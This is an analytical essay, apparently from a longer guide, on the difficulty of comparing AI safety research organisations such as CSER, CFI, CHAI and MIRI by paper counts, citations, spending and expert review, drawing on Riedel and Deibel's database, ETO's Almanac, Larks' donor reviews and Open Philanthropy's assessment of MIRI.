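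They split the items into technical safety and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, policy, governance and deployment strategy. Philosophy papers could go in either category, since those on how an AI should make decisions counted as technical and those on how society ought to deploy AI counted as meta. MIRI's decision theory therefore counted as technical safety, as did CHAI's machine learning.

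Riedel and Deibel usually linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or if the paper thanked it for funding. When several of the 17 organisations stood behind one paper, each got an equal share of the paper and of its citations. This is *fractional counting*. For an organisation i,

fractional papers(i) = sum of 1 / n(p) over all papers p linked to i

where n(p) is the number of tracked organisations linked to paper p.

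Riedel and Deibel show the totals for each organisation only in charts, so exact figures have to be recomputed from the spreadsheet they released. In the text, they name CHAI among the largest producers of technical safety papers, with DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). A review for donors from the same month used their data to rank organisations by citations. It put CHAI second in technical safety and MIRI third. In meta safety, it put FHI far ahead, followed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, with CSER and CFI both third. It also ranked OpenAI third in technical safety, so these ranks are only approximate.

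All four organisations were therefore near the top of one list or the other, and neither type was clearly ahead. A single ranking would require a way to weigh machine learning citations against policy citations, which the database does not provide.

Riedel and Deibel called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive" and thought that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. They also couldn't explain why the tracked organisations produced 73 formal papers on technical safety in 2019 but only 50 in 2020, with no such drop in meta safety. The pandemic might have been the cause, or researchers might not yet have told their organisations about new papers. Because they had no convincing explanation, Riedel and Deibel warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

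### Credit for joint papers

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 paper on checking developers' claims, had authors from at least five of the tracked organisations, namely OpenAI, FHI, CSER, CFI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If those five share credit equally, CSER gets credit for a fifth of the paper whether its staff wrote most of the text or commented on one draft. Riedel and Deibel knew the real contributions differed but had no practical way to measure them.

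Fractional counting stops one paper from being counted five times in the field's total, but it also makes the result depend on where the evaluator draws the boundaries between organisations. In an invented example, CSER and CFI write ten papers together, and CHAI writes ten with colleagues in other Berkeley laboratories that the evaluator doesn't track. CSER and CFI get five papers each and CHAI gets ten, even though the amount of collaboration is the same in both places. If the evaluator treated the two Cambridge centres as one organisation, they would also get ten.

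Dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors instead would avoid this. If one of a paper's ten authors works at CSER, CSER gets a tenth of the credit, regardless of who employs the other nine. But this method treats all authors as equal, and it favours fields such as philosophy, where people often write alone.

How papers are credited to organisations can change the count a great deal. In a recent classification of the papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, Google DeepMind's name was on 107 safety papers. Its total fell to 42 when each paper was credited only to the organisation that appeared to have led the work.

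### Current counts from the Emerging Technology Observatory

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes newer and much larger counts. The *AI safety* page of its Research Almanac covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The University of California, Berkeley, ranks sixth among organisations with 412 articles. Microsoft ranks tenth with 326, and Cambridge is not in the top ten, so Cambridge has at most 326.

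That total is more than 150 times Riedel and Deibel's, mainly because the definitions differ so much. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, in real conditions. This includes work on robustness, bias and ways of explaining a model's decisions, even if the author has never considered TAI. It usually excludes research agendas and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Public policy research and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify.

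CHAI's work on learning human preferences fits this definition well. Much of CSER's and CFI's work doesn't, and MIRI's draft treaty probably doesn't either. Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper on the labels "near-term" and "long-term" is almost purely reframing. A low count for Cambridge would therefore be weak evidence that its researchers do little to make AI safer.

ETO also relies on a machine-learning classifier to sort the articles, and ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, the collection behind the Almanac, gives the error rates. Of the articles that the classifier marked as safety in a test, 73.1% deserved the label. It found 79.8% of those that did deserve it. If the same rates held for Berkeley, about 301 of its 412 articles would be genuine, and the true total, including the missed ones, would be

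412 × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 377

The two kinds of error partly cancel out for a large university, but they may not for a centre with twenty papers in an unusual style. Human readers also found the definition hard to apply. When other researchers relabelled 256 of the articles that ETO's staff had read, they agreed with the staff's labels 75% of the time.

The greater obstacle is that the Almanac lists whole universities and companies, so none of the four organisations appears by name. CHAI's papers are included in Berkeley's 412, along with those of every other laboratory on the campus. ETO's *Documentation* explains that the Almanac counts a joint article once for each organisation, so Berkeley gets full credit even if only one author in ten works there.

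Better affiliation data would help with part of this. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that automatic matching already links papers to most academic institutions with over 98% precision and over 90% recall. In February 2026, infoDOCKET (2026) carried the announcement of the first open affiliation data for all arXiv preprints up to December 2025. Someone could search these affiliations for the four organisations' names, but the search would still miss a CHAI student who signs a paper only "UC Berkeley".

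The Almanac's past counts are a reason not to make much of small differences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, found about 45,000 articles, 30% of them with American authors. That is about 13,500 American articles, compared with 11,829 in the current edition. The American total should have risen, because the newer edition replaced 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. It probably fell because of changes to the data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a reworking of the affiliation records between the two editions. If a revision can remove about an eighth of a country's articles, it can easily reverse the order of two organisations a few dozen articles apart.

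ETO advises against using the Almanac alone to decide which organisations are ahead. Its data are useful for questions about the whole field, such as how fast it is growing, but are almost no help to a donor choosing between CSER and MIRI.

### Unpublished research and forum posts

By 2020, MIRI's default was not to publish its research. One reason for such a policy is that ideas about how advanced AI might work can also help people build it. As a result, the only formal MIRI papers from 2020 in Riedel and Deibel's database had come out as preprints several years earlier. *Cheating Death in Damascus* had been available since at least 2017, but the database dated it 2020, when a journal published it. MIRI's 2020 count therefore included old work and hardly any of what its staff did that year.

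An organisation that publishes a tenth of its research gets the same count as one that does a tenth as much and publishes all of it. An evaluator who cannot see the unpublished research cannot tell the two apart. The count clearly understates how much research MIRI did.

It is less clear that the count is unfair as a measure of yield. Unpublished work can still guide the organisation's own decisions, and withholding a dangerous result may be more useful than publishing a harmless one. But other researchers can't build on work they haven't seen or find mistakes in it. MIRI had lost much of its hope in this research by the end of 2020. In hindsight, a donor who gave MIRI little credit for research it withheld was probably not far wrong, though nobody outside MIRI could have known that at the time.

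Leaving out forum posts also lowers MIRI's total, because its researchers often post their ideas on forums first and sometimes never write them up as papers. Riedel and Deibel excluded posts from the totals because they had collected them haphazardly. Across all organisations, they found that the number of formal papers on technical safety fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, but that the total rose when they included web content.

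Counting each post as a paper would overstate the output of organisations that publish many posts, because a typical post is a smaller piece of research. An organisation could also raise its score by publishing one argument in six parts. Giving each post a fixed fraction of a paper's weight might be fairer, but any fraction would be wrong for many posts, since some are long technical papers in all but format and others are announcements.

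Counts based on conferences leave out even more. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference classification, only 26 were about policy and governance and 27 about agent foundations. CSER and MIRI could have done excellent work in those years and still hardly have appeared in the counts.

### Large groups with loose membership

CHAI has the opposite advantage, because its professors, students and affiliates publish a great deal. One of CHAI's 2021 papers is *PEBBLE*, by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, about training an AI agent with less human feedback. Abbeel is one of CHAI's leaders, but he also runs a large robotics laboratory at Berkeley, so the paper might well have existed without CHAI.

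If credit is assigned by affiliation, CHAI can get all the credit for that paper even if another grant paid for the work. MIRI gains much less from this rule because most of its researchers are its own employees. An evaluator could reduce the difference by asking each author what share of their time on a paper the organisation paid for. This would take many emails, and the answers would often be guesses.

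The lists of papers that organisations send to evaluators introduce a related bias. A centre with an administrator who keeps a complete list will look more productive than one where nobody has updated the website for a year. For the same reason, a current comparison should not count CSER's papers from its own list and another organisation's from a search engine.

### Comparing citations across fields

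Counting citations instead of papers should give trivial papers less weight, since few people cite them, but raw citation totals also favour CHAI over CSER and CFI for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Machine-learning researchers publish quickly and cite many recent papers, while lawyers and philosophers publish more slowly and in smaller fields.

*Field normalisation* corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year:

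normalised citations = c / e

where c is the number of citations to the paper and e is the average. A score of 1 means that the paper has the usual number for its field and age. Here is an invented example with three papers from the same year.

| Paper | Citations | Field average | Normalised citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Law | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Philosophy | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |

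The machine-learning paper has five times as many citations as the law paper but half its normalised score. To apply this to an organisation's joint papers, an evaluator can multiply each score by the organisation's fraction of the paper and add up the results:

score(i) = sum of (1 / n(p)) × (c(p) / e(p))

A paper's citation score relative to its field depends on which field the evaluator assigns it to. For 2018 to 2023, ETO found an average of 28 citations for an AI safety article and 16 for an AI article in general. Ignoring differences between years, a safety paper with 28 citations would score 1.75 against all AI papers but only 1 against other safety papers. Many of CSER's papers could reasonably count as law, international relations or AI, so an evaluator who wanted a high score could choose the field with the lowest average.

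A journal article that spent three years as a preprint has been gathering citations since before its official publication date. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, for example, would have an unfair advantage over other papers from 2020. Averages are also sensitive to a few famous papers, so some analysts prefer percentiles. ETO's corpus has a citation percentile for each article, but it compares the article with all others from the same year regardless of field, so it doesn't adjust for different citation rates in law and machine learning.

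Even perfectly corrected citation counts measure only how much attention papers receive from other academics, and a CSER report that changed a minister's mind may have no citations.

### Papers written by AI

The number of papers used to be a rough measure of effort, because each one took a researcher weeks or months to write. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). This is twice the number of formal papers on TAI safety that Riedel and Deibel found from 17 organisations over five years.

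The manuscripts are about mathematics, so no sensible inclusion rule would count them as AI safety. But an alignment-focused organisation could use a similar model to write about agent foundations, and a broad-mandate centre could use one for policy reports. Suppose an organisation spends $1 million on ten papers, or $100,000 each, then spends $10,000 to have a model write 90 more. The cost per paper falls to $10,100, nearly a tenfold improvement, even if nobody reads the new papers.

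Machine-written papers could also distort field normalisation. If 100 papers in a field have an average of 10 citations and someone adds 100 papers with none, the average falls to 5. Every older paper's normalised score then doubles without any new citations. But if the new papers contain long reference lists, they will raise the citation counts of the works they cite.

Ignoring all AI-written work would be a mistake, since some of it may be very good. Many of the OpenAI manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI said that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Governance work has no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to read a policy report to find out whether it is right, which takes a lot of time. For papers from 2026 onwards, an evaluator would do better to have experts judge a sample from each organisation than to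 count everything.

### What the organisations spend

The best figures for comparing three of the organisations are from 2021, when the same annual review for donors listed spending of $1.3 million for CSER, $1.25 million for CHAI and about $7.5 million for MIRI. CHAI had planned to spend $2.2 million but spent much less because of the pandemic.

The review's figure of $1.3 million for CSER's spending in 2021 may be in pounds. The review gave the centre's spending for the year before as $854,000, but its previous edition had reported the same number in pounds. CSER had also planned to spend £1.2 million in 2020–21, which is close to £1.3 million. If the figure is in pounds, CSER spent about $1.8 million in 2021, nearly 40% more than the review suggests. The examples below still use $1.3 million.

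Newer spending figures are patchy. MIRI estimated its 2025 spending at about $7.1 million, and as an American charity it has to file public tax returns. CSER, CFI and CHAI are parts of universities and don't have to publish their own accounts. CFI's founding grant of £10 million averages £1 million a year over ten years, but that excludes any other grants it has won.

*AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes an attempt, made for MATS Research in spring 2026, to establish the headcount and spending of every organisation in the field, almost entirely from public information. The author expected MATS to publish the results later that year. Such a survey would help, but it would have to deal with how universities account for money.

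A university centre has direct costs, such as salaries and travel, and indirect costs, or overheads, for the buildings, libraries, computer services and payroll staff that the university provides. Funders differ in how much of the overheads they will pay. If a project has direct costs of $1 million and uses $500,000 of university services, a funder that allows 10% for overheads will pay $1.1 million and the university must cover the other $400,000. The project's cost could appear as $1 million, $1.1 million or $1.5 million, depending on whether the evaluator uses the direct costs, the grant or the full cost.

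MIRI pays its own rent and administrators, so its total spending includes both. Comparing that total with the direct costs of CSER or CHAI, which exclude these expenses, makes the university centres look cheaper than they are. Professors' salaries add to the difference, since the university may pay a professor for teaching and research without any of that salary appearing in the centre's budget.

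The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, has provided university groups, including CSER and CHAI, with services such as hiring engineers and assistants. Riedel and Deibel noted that it did not require researchers to acknowledge this help in their papers. The full cost of a paper may therefore be split between a centre, a university and a charity that the researchers did not acknowledge.

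A *restricted grant* is money that the recipient may spend only on an agreed purpose. CSER depended on grants due to end at different times between early 2022 and mid-2024. If a funder has paid for research on volcanoes, CSER can't move the money to AI even if AI becomes more urgent. Its total budget therefore overstates what it could have spent on AI safety. MIRI can generally redirect an unrestricted donation when it changes its strategy, as it did after 2020.

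Restricting a gift to AI doesn't always increase a centre's spending on AI. Suppose a centre has $500,000 of unrestricted money and plans to spend $200,000 of it on AI. A donor then gives $200,000 for AI only. The centre can keep to the terms of the gift and move its own $200,000 to another subject, so spending on AI stays at $200,000. Before giving, a donor should ask what the centre would spend on AI without the gift.

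Counting staff time avoids some of these accounting problems, because a year of full-time work means much the same in Berkeley and Cambridge, but the result still depends on which staff an evaluator includes. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists MIRI under agent foundations with 10 full-time staff and gives 2024 as the year it closed. That may be a fair description of a research programme, but a year later the organisation was still open and spending millions of dollars.

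### Cost per paper in 2021

The donors' review also described the AI safety work that its author thought most relevant from each organisation. Dividing spending by the number of items gives these results.

| Organisation | Spending | Items listed | Spending per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | $1.3 million | 5 | $260,000 |
| CHAI | $1.25 million | 12 | about $104,000 |
| MIRI | about $7.5 million | 4 | about $1.9 million |

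On these numbers, MIRI's items cost about seven times as much as CSER's and eighteen times as much as CHAI's, but that isn't enough to conclude that MIRI had a much lower yield.

CSER's five papers were on AI law, regulation and policy, but its budget also paid for research on other risks. The review listed joint papers under the first author's organisation, so CSER got no credit for its part in *Future Proof*, which was listed under FHI. CSER got full credit for one of the five papers even though it had a co-author from the AI company Anthropic. Excluding spending on other risks would lower CSER's cost per paper, while splitting credit for joint papers could raise or lower it.

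MIRI's four items were a mathematical paper by Scott Garrabrant on inferring cause and effect, two published discussions involving Yudkowsky, and an announcement of prizes for a new kind of training data. Counting only formal papers would leave MIRI with one and raise its cost per item to $7.5 million. Most of MIRI's research was unpublished. It was also closing its main research programme that year, and most of its engineers left. Some of the $7.5 million must have paid for work that was never going to produce a public document.

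CHAI's low figure is no more reliable. The reviewer described its list as only a sample of a much larger output, so a complete count would make CHAI look even cheaper. Fully accounting for the professors' time and other grants would make it look more expensive, but we can't tell from these figures which correction would be larger.

Timing affects all three. A paper published in 2021 may result from work done in 2019, so dividing one year's papers by the same year's spending mixes two periods. Averaging over five years would reduce this problem for a stable centre, but for MIRI it would combine the end of one strategy with the start of another.

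Even with perfect accounts, dividing spending by publications would give the cost of a document, not the cost of reducing risk. Cost per paper is mainly useful for finding figures that need explaining. A donor who sees $1.9 million per item at MIRI should ask where the money went, and in 2021 there was a reasonable answer.

### Charging AI work with its own costs

The *attributable cost* of a centre's AI work is the part of its budget that paid for that work. In principle,

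attributable cost = direct cost of AI work + (AI share of staff time × shared costs)

where the shared costs are things like administration and rent. Few outsiders have the figures for this, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the whole budget by the share of researchers who work on AI.

Suppose that 5 of CSER's 23 researchers do relevant work. These numbers are NunoSempere's and are only an illustration, because he was not sorting people by their work on AI. With a budget of $1.3 million, the two ways of charging the cost give these results.

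| Method | Cost charged to AI safety | Cost per relevant researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
| Share of researchers (5/23) | about $283,000 | about $57,000 |

The first method makes the centre look 23/5 = 4.6 times as expensive as the second does. This ratio doesn't depend on the budget. If the 4 researchers whom NunoSempere was unsure about also did relevant work, the ratio would be 23/9, or about 2.6.

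The lower figure is suspicious in its own right, because it is hard to employ a full-time researcher in Cambridge and pay for a share of six support staff on $57,000 a year. Perhaps the budget was in pounds, or some of the 23 worked part-time or had salaries from elsewhere. An evaluator who got this answer should check the inputs before using it.

Charging the whole budget suits a donor who cares only about AI and plans to make an unrestricted gift. If CSER divides new money among subjects as it has in the past, a $100,000 gift pays for about $22,000 of relevant work, and the rest goes to subjects the donor doesn't value. For that donor, AI safety work at CSER costs 4.6 times as much.

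Counting only the AI share of the centre's costs suits a donor who can restrict the gift to AI research, provided the centre doesn't move its own money out of AI in response. It also suits someone who wants to know whether CSER's AI researchers are good value compared with researchers elsewhere. If the gift would fund one specific post, the cost of that post is a better figure to use than either of the others.

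A donor who also cares about pandemics and climate change should use the whole budget as the cost but count the useful work on all those subjects. A university reviewing a centre should do the same and add the overheads it pays itself.

The same choices apply to MIRI now that it does several things. Its governance team had six workshop papers by mid-2026. Dividing MIRI's projected spending of $8 million for the year by six gives about $1.3 million per paper, but that includes the cost of the interviews, the news channel and the rest of the communications work. An unrestricted gift to MIRI pays for all of that. If a donor wants to fund only governance research, the "Research" heading in MIRI's budget is a better place to start.

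## Expert judgement of research quality

Counting papers does not measure their quality, which someone has to judge by reading them. Each December from 2016 to 2021, an investor writing under the pseudonym Larks published a long review of the year's AI safety research. The last of these reviews supplied the 2021 spending figures above. The series is the longest-running public comparison to cover both broad-mandate centres and alignment-focused organisations. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks compared the job to that of a securities analyst looking at possible investments.

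### How the reviews worked

Larks relied mainly on public papers and a few emailed questions. For the 2021 edition he read work from December 2020 to November 2021, wrote a paragraph on each paper he thought relevant, and called a few of them excellent. He sent drafts to the organisations before publishing so they could correct mistakes.

He then compared each organisation's output with its budget to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness. He also divided its cash and pledged funding by its planned spending for the next year to see how urgently it needed money. In 2021 this gave about five years for MIRI and six for CHAI, so neither was short of money. He didn't think the calculation meant much for CSER, which depended on grants with fixed end dates.

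Larks used no formula for the final ranking. In an early edition, he admitted that he had again failed to reduce the choice of charity to a science and had weighed output against resources subjectively. He wrote his conclusions in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could form their own before reading his.

He preferred track records to impressions of people. Many funders look for a brilliant person to back, and he worried that this favours good talkers and the funder's friends. Judging past output puts new organisations at a disadvantage, but he thought donors who knew the founders well should fund such organisations.

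### The verdicts on the four organisations

Larks at first saw MIRI as a long-shot bet on one view of how AI would develop, but thought it "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right. He donated to it for many years and stopped in 2018, when MIRI decided to keep most of its results secret.

Outsiders can't tell valuable secret work from no work at all, so he thought charlatans could take advantage of donors who fund it on trust. He also saw a risk in refusing to fund it, because researchers would then have a financial reason to reveal dangerous results. He considered having major donors read the secret work and vouch for it, but he knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. When MIRI gave up on its newer research at the end of 2020, his opinion barely changed, because he had never given the secret work much credit.

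In the 2018 edition, the reviewer examined CHAI in detail for the first time and was impressed enough by the quality and volume of its work to donate to it. He thought it dealt with mainstream academia better than many other organisations did, though this meant that some of its research had little connection to extreme risks. He especially admired a weekly newsletter on alignment research by Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, which a count of papers would not include.

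CSER did less well. He had previously criticised it for producing too little, and although it published more in 2018, he worried that its topics were too eclectic. That year's work included papers on geoengineering and on allocating research money by lottery, as well as a modification that added superintelligence to the computer game *Civilization V*. He compared CSER with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a much smaller group that also studies several risks. GCRI spent about $140,000 in 2018, while CSER's annual budget was about $1 million. He wasn't sure that GCRI had produced any less, and he donated to it.

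CFI had its own section in 2020 but not in 2018 or 2021. He summarised eight of its papers, several in a single sentence, and tagged five as near-term. He thought Jess Whittlestone had done some of CFI's best work, but she had just moved to CSER.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | More output than before, on eclectic topics | Mixed reviews of individual papers | One excellent paper, but many staff not focused on the long-term future |
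| CFI | No section | Mostly near-term work | No section |
| MIRI | Almost nothing published | Three insightful forum posts | One excellent paper, most work still secret |
| CHAI | Impressive quality and volume | Very large output | Very large output, no paper called excellent |

In the 2021 edition, the reviewer called one CSER paper excellent: Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's study of whether AI companies that cooperate on safety would break European competition law. He gave the same rating to one MIRI paper, Scott Garrabrant's work on cause and effect. He did not call any of CHAI's twelve items excellent.

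CHAI had the lowest cost per item in the earlier calculation, but it ranks last if only the excellent papers count, because it has none. One reader's highest grades from one year are far too little evidence for a ranking, but they show that the result depends heavily on whether an evaluator wants many useful papers or a few outstanding ones.

The 2021 edition was the last, though he seems to have meant to continue, since he advertised in it for a research assistant to help with the next one. He wrote that there was more to cover each year and that he had less time. More of the best research was coming from companies that didn't need donations, many of the nonprofits were already well funded, and he had conflicts of interest that he couldn't disclose. He gave that year's money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, and no longer chose any of the four.

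### What the evaluator thinks will work

Two people can agree on how good every paper is and still rank the organisations differently, because they have different views of how research makes AI safer. Such a view is often called a *theory of change*.

The theory behind these reviews was that good research attracts more researchers. Someone finds an interesting problem, which draws clever people into the field. When they solve it, the field gains prestige and attracts more people. Eventually enough AI researchers care about safety that they choose safer methods voluntarily. Politicians and voters play no part in this theory.

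He therefore judged papers rather than outreach, partly because papers were easier to measure and partly because he thought progress had to come from persuading AI researchers. He valued technical work well above most writing on strategy, which he thought added little and which interested people would probably produce anyway. This put the Cambridge centres, CSER and CFI, at a large disadvantage, since most of their AI work is on strategy, policy or ethics.

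An invented example shows how much this can matter. Organisation A publishes four technical papers and one on policy. Organisation B publishes one technical paper and six on policy. All twelve are equally good of their kind. If a technical paper is worth 1 and a policy paper is worth *w*, then

score of A = 4 + w

score of B = 1 + 6w

A and B score equally when a policy paper is worth 0.6 times as much as a technical one (*w* = 0.6). An evaluator who sets *w* at 0.5 puts A ahead, while one who sets it at 0.75 puts B ahead, and rereading the papers won't settle their disagreement over the weight.

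The theory of change also matters for the choice between MIRI and CHAI. In 2018 he suggested that donors who wanted to make current machine-learning systems safer would probably prefer CHAI, while those who wanted to reason directly about superintelligence would probably prefer MIRI. Work on current systems gives researchers quicker feedback, but other people are more likely to do it anyway. Reasoning about superintelligence is more neglected but requires more faith in theoretical arguments. He said he wasn't sure how to weigh the two.

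His most disputable view was that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. He argued that governments make technical policy by consulting experts, so no useful policy would come before leading AI researchers agreed. He also thought that a public campaign might look like ignorant hostility to technology, as opposition to genetically modified food did, and that researchers who resented regulation would be harder to persuade to take extra care.

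The laws passed since then count against part of this. In 2021 he pointed out that the European Union's draft AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, and so exempted very general systems not used for a high-risk purpose. He doubted that the EU would fix such faults later, but the Act it adopted in 2024 puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable models. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. AI researchers had not reached agreement before either law passed.

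Other events fit his view better. In 2023, many leading researchers signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, so politicians were hearing from experts as well as campaigners. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that prominent researchers had argued over in public. The laws that did pass may also do little to reduce extreme risk, in which case they aren't the useful policy he had in mind.

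His prediction that no useful policy would come without expert agreement now looks too strong. His claim that public campaigns do harm is still untested, and it matters more for MIRI, which has made such a campaign its main work. If he is right, a successful book tour could lower MIRI's score. MIRI's leaders, who now put communication and policy ahead of research, could assess the same outputs and reverse all the weights.

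### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of AI safety work at the time, asked its technical advisers and some outside academics to judge MIRI's research. They read a selection of MIRI's papers on agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda. It also concluded, with less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It compared the work it reviewed to what a clever graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

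Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, less than it could have given. Its reasons for making the grant did not depend on the papers being good. It doubted its own review, because MIRI had worked on the subject for years when few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge the results. It also thought that MIRI had drawn people into the field, and that supporting an unusual approach would widen the range of ideas.

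Shortly afterwards, MIRI published a paper on *logical induction*, which describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. A machine-learning researcher respected by Open Philanthropy's advisers reviewed this work very favourably, and in 2017 the foundation granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Most of its advisers remained sceptical, but the foundation now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research might be extremely valuable.

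One strong review therefore had a large effect on the funding, which may have been reasonable. A donor looking for a small chance of a very large success should take one excellent judge's enthusiasm seriously, even when the other judges don't share it. But a donor who keeps asking new experts will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. By then MIRI was publishing very little, so these grants can't have depended much on outsiders reading its new papers. The programme that MIRI's leaders gave up on in 2020 was mostly the engineering-heavy one they had started in 2017, after the review, so their decision doesn't simply confirm the original doubts.

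No funder seems to have published a comparable assessment of CSER or CFI, in which it asked specialists to read a selection of papers and explained its verdict. NunoSempere's quick impression of CSER's staff is much weaker evidence, and the British government's assessment of university research grades whole subject areas rather than centres like these. MIRI has a worse reputation for research quality in some circles partly because somebody checked its work and published the result. The lack of a bad review of the Cambridge centres therefore doesn't show that their research is good.

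### Comparing works in pairs

Marks out of ten are hard to use because one judge's 8 may be another's 6, and a paper marked 8 may be worth a hundred times as much as one marked 4. *Pairwise comparison* avoids these problems by asking a judge how many times more valuable one work is than another.

Suppose a judge says that A is 4 times as valuable as B, B is 5 times as valuable as C, and A is 10 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is 20 times as valuable as C, which contradicts the third. People are usually inconsistent in this way. The evaluator looks for the set of values that comes closest to all three answers.

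The first step is to take logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. If r(i, j) is the judge's answer for works i and j, and x(i) is the logarithm of the value of work i, then a perfectly consistent judge would give

ln r(i, j) = x(i) − x(j)

Since no judge is perfectly consistent, the evaluator chooses the values of x that make the total squared error as small as possible:

minimise the sum of (ln r(i, j) − x(i) + x(j))² over all pairs compared

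The last step is to convert the logarithms back into ordinary values and scale them so that one work has a value of 1. In the example, if C is 1, then B is about 4.0 and A is about 12.6. The fitted ratio of A to C lies between the judge's direct answer of 10 and the 20 implied by the other answers.

Comparing every pair becomes slow as the list grows. With *n* works there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 works need 105 comparisons. A method that sorts the works as it goes can rank them with 45 or fewer, but it leaves fewer chances to catch inconsistencies.

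Taking the ordinary average of several judges' comparisons can give contradictory results. Suppose three judges say that a CSER report is worth 0.1, 1 and 100 times as much as a MIRI paper. Their average is about 34, so the report seems much better. If the evaluator instead asks how many times as valuable the paper is, the same judges answer 10, 1 and 0.01, which average about 3.7, so the paper seems better. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three answers multiplied together, avoids this contradiction. It gives about 2.2 for the report and 1/2.2 for the paper.

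Even so, the average of 2.2 summarises the panel poorly and matters less than the spread, since one judge prefers the paper by a factor of ten and another prefers the report by a factor of a hundred.

NunoSempere tried the method on real research in 2022. Six researchers from the effective altruism movement each spent one to two hours comparing 15 research documents. Their answers differed greatly. Asking for the same comparison in different ways also gave different results, so some of the variation came from the method rather than real disagreement.

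In a second experiment that year, six researchers estimated the relative value of nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. NunoSempere thought such exercises were useful for getting a rough first evaluation or finding where people disagree. For important decisions, he recommended spending more time and modelling how each grant was supposed to have an effect.

Neither experiment compared whole organisations, and six people from one movement can't represent all the experts a university or donor might ask. But if people with so much in common still disagree widely, a difference of 20% or even a factor of two between CSER and CHAI would mean very little.

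Ratios also only work if both items have positive value. A judge who thinks a paper mainly helped companies build more dangerous systems can't express that by saying it is worth a tenth as much as something else. The evaluator would have to ask about harmful work separately.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgements

Most panels have to agree on one list of grants, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure lets its evaluators keep disagreeing. The fund, whose largest funder is CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave away about $19.4 million in 2021, including roughly $13.8 million for AI-related work.

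Each evaluator studies a set of applications and, for each one, draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. A small group might make excellent use of its first $100,000 and have little use for more. The evaluators discuss their curves and can revise them. The funders then decide how much weight to give each evaluator.

A program uses the curves to simulate spending the money in small steps. Each evaluator's share goes wherever that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good, taking into account what the others have already given. The funders look at the result and make the final decision.

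The procedure deliberately favours applications that at least one evaluator is excited about. Suppose two evaluators score an unusual project 9 and 2, and a conventional one 6 and 6. A committee that averaged the scores would fund the conventional project first, by 6 to 5.5. Under the fund's procedure, the first evaluator's money can go to the unusual project and the second's to the conventional one. A group like MIRI, which some experts admire and others think is on the wrong track, should do better under this procedure than with a committee.

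The resulting grants are not a ranking of research quality. The curves show the value of an additional dollar, so a centre that does excellent work but already has six years of funding could rightly get nothing. The amounts also depend on who applied that year and who was on the panel. A controversial group may have received a grant only because one panel member with money to allocate thought highly of it.

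### Bias and what to do about it

Nearly everyone who knows the field well enough to judge it has some connection to the organisations. Larks was unusually open about this. In 2018 he said that he had been a summer fellow at MIRI and had friends at MIRI, CSER and CHAI. In 2021 he had so many conflicts of interest that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review.

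Money creates a similar problem for the whole field. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave CHAI $12 million and, by his estimate, spent about $68.5 million on AI. Almost anyone able to evaluate its decisions had either received its money or might want some later. Even an honest evaluator might hesitate to publish a harsh review of a group that Open Philanthropy supports. Evaluators who depend on the same donor as the organisations they review are also likely to share that donor's theory of change, and therefore to find its choices sensible.

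Reviewers withhold some negative judgements out of politeness. Larks thought the field was producing a lot of poor research, but he mostly followed the custom of ignoring it, partly because he disliked conflict. He knew this had a drawback, since several times he had learned only by chance that people he respected thought a paper he admired was very bad. In 2018 one organisation asked him to remove its section after publication, and he reluctantly agreed. His silence about a paper could therefore mean that he hadn't seen it or that he thought it was irrelevant or bad.

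Judges find some work easier to read than other work. One judge, an investor, didn't generally check proofs, and he admitted he could evaluate essays more easily than technical papers, even though he thought the technical papers were much more valuable. The one CSER paper he called excellent was on competition law, which an investor is well placed to follow. In his comments on CHAI's machine-learning papers, he sometimes said he hadn't understood a step.

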